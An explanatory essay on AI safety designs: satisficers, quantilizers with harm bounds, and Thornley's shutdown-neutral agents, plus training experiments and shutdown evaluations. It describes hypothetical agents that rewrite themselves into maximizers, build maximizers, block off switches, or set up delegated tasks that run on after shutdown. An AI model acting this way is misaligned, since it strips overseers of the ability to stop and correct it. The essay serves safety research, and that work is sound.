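A satisficer in Simon's sense stops at the first option that meets its aspiration level, so it might seem to have no reason to take over the world to make a few more paperclips. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) questions whether such an agent would remain a satisficer. Armstrong defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If the level is 9 paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made 10.

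A satisficer sometimes passes over the action with the highest expected utility, which a maximizer would always take. A maximizer is therefore at least as good as a satisficer by the satisficer's own utility function. If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, turning itself into a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach the expected utility it is aiming for.

A commenter supplied a case in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only a maximizer can expect the 9 she wants,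 so she rewrites herself as one. If she chose a whole strategy in advance and stuck to it, she could act like a maximizer without rewriting herself.

Other readers objected that a satisficer has no reason to change if it can already reach its level. But if Sally needed only 8.5 paperclips, she would be content either to stay as she was or to become a maximizer, because both choices meet her level. Armstrong's definition doesn't specify which satisfactory option the agent will take, and some of them may be dangerous.

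One proposed remedy is to cap the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. The capped agent would value that gamble at only 0.000009 and prefer to make nine paperclips. But the capped agent is still a maximizer. If it is 99% sure that it has nine paperclips, it gains by recounting them repeatedly. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that his kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and that the capped agent already is one.

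A satisficer that cannot rewrite itself might instead build a maximizer to do its work. If that work were making paperclips, the maximizer might keep making them after the satisficer had enough.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Taylor's quantilizer has a definite rule for choosing among good options. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action according to some trusted source, such as a person doing the same job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random:

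P(a) = γ(a)/q if action a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

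The rule limits harm even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of γ(a)/q × c(a) over the top actions. Adding the remaining actions to the sum can't make it smaller, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

where the sum runs over all actions and equals the expected harm from the person. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the person would.

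Suppose a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of taking an action that crashes the market and does a million points of harm, so the expected harm is 1 point per decision. The quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, so its expected harm is at most 10 points. A maximizer would take the action every time if it calculated that crashing the market was the most profitable option, doing a million points of harm per decision.

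*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even if you can't be sure that any particular apple is good, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might leave only bad ones to choose from.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee does better. To cause at most ten times the person's harm, whichever actions turn out to be harmful, an agent can't take any action more than ten times as often as the person does, because that action might be the only harmful one. The agent gains the most utility by taking the best actions as often as that limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does. According to *when to use quantilization*, the different values of q give the best available trades between utility and the guaranteed limit on harm.

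The ceiling also applies to brilliant actions. If a human researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing the experiment that leads to a cure, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a one-in-100,000 chance, even if it correctly ranks that experiment first.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Suppose a crash requires six trades in a row, each of which a human would make one time in ten. The human has a one-in-a-million chance of making all six. But if each of those trades happens to make up the entire top tenth of the options at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is certain to make all six and cause the crash. It could avoid this by quantilizing over whole sequences of trades, but then it would have to plan all of them in advance.

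The guarantee is also weak when ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. If a trader gains 1,000 points half the time and loses 1,000 the other half, the expected harm from the losses alone is 500. With q = 0.1, the guarantee allows expected harm of up to 5,000, which is more than the trader could lose on any one trade.

MIRI argues that a quantilizer may be less likely than a satisficer to hand its work to a maximizer, because using a maximizer is often a good way to reach a set level of utility but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the person it imitates would hand over one decision in a million, a quantilizer that can make any action at most ten times as likely will do so at most once in 100,000. The protection is weaker when that person uses optimizers more often. A software engineer might set one up for one decision in fifty, which would allow the quantilizer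 to do so for one in five. The quantilizer also stays limited only because actions that would remove the limit are rare, not because it has a goal of staying limited.

The design also needs an agent that can choose at random, and language models are bad at this. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they fail to sample from relatively simple distributions. For example, they heavily favoured option C when asked to write multiple-choice questions. But frontier models could convert samples from one standard distribution to another, so a designer could give them random numbers from an outside source.

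### No preference about how long to run

The last design concerns shutdown. Most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on. For example, a delivery robot can't deliver parcels when it is off. A designer could reverse this by giving the robot a negative reward at every moment until it shuts down. But *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that such an agent, though fairly safe, would shut itself down instead of working.

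Thornley proposes an agent that doesn't care either way. Under the condition defined in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent has a preference between two trajectories (possible courses of events) only if they are the same length. It prefers delivering five parcels by noon to delivering three by noon. But it has no preference between delivering three parcels by noon and fifty by six o'clock, much as Jane has none between singing and being an astronaut.

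This alone doesn't determine what the robot will do about its off switch. In 2025 Thornley argued that, given some further conditions, such an agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the robot's owner will probably switch it off at noon, and the robot could block the switch by giving up one delivery.

| | If it runs until noon | If it runs until six |
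|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90% chance, 3 parcels | 10% chance, 10 parcels |
| Blocks the switch | 10% chance, 2 parcels | 90% chance, 9 parcels |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the switch because blocking gives an expected 8.3 parcels (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9), compared with 3.7 (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10) for leaving it alone. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Blocking leaves it with one parcel fewer whether it runs until noon or until six, so it leaves the switch alone.

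This works because blocking the switch uses up something the robot values. If the robot could ignore the request to shut down without losing anything, it would have no reason to obey. Its neutrality could also be a nuisance. If charging the battery took as long as one delivery and only made the robot run longer, it would decline to charge for the same reason it declines to block the switch, unless its designers made charging part of its job.

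*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way. The agents played games on small grids and could make a game last longer by moving onto a button. The researchers wanted them to be useful, meaning that they did well at whatever length the game turned out to be, and neutral, meaning that they chose at random among the available lengths. In training, the researchers reduced the reward for repeating a length.

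A simplified version shows why this encourages random choice. Suppose an agent plays two games and chooses a long or short length for each. It earns 1 point for each game it plays perfectly, but only half a point for the second if it repeats the first game's length. If it always picks the long game, it earns 1.5 points. If it tosses a coin each time, it earns 1.5 when the lengths match and 2 when they differ. That averages 1.75, the best an agent can do if it can't remember its earlier choice.

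Cullen and colleagues' agents learned to be nearly as useful and neutral as possible, and in 2026 the researchers concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown. But the games are very simple, and an agent that chooses lengths at random will still press the button some of the time. The experiment tests whether training can produce neutrality, but whether neutral agents would leave a real off switch alone depends on the further step in Thornley's argument.

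*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test this behaviour in agents that do more realistic work. It inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recording of an agent's work on a task, then lets the agent stop, postpone, refuse or check whether the request came from its operator. Researchers could use such a test to compare agents with and without Thornley's training, both early and late in a task.

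A neutral agent would also have some reason to keep its neutrality. If it built a successor that wanted to run as long as possible, the successor would block the switch and lose a parcel at every length, which the neutral agent counts as worse. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents gain by completing their preferences, which would give the agent a reason to abandon neutrality. But if Petersen is right, an agent that plans ahead loses nothing by leaving them incomplete.

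Thornley's condition still lets the agent have preferences between trajectories of equal length, and these could cause trouble if the designers define length carelessly. Suppose the robot could spend the morning setting up a helper that delivers twenty parcels after the robot is switched off at noon. If the robot counts those parcels as part of its own half-day, it will prefer that half-day to one in which it delivered three parcels itself. Its designers would have to make sure the robot counted nothing that happened after the shutdown.

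*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the practical side of this problem. Before someone stops an agent, it may have delegated work, scheduled an action, or set up a program to start a task if the agent's regular signal stops. The paper proposes that evaluators record everything each agent starts or delegates, and protect the records and the shutdown controls from the agents. Even with these measures, a shutdown can stop only what the evaluators still control.
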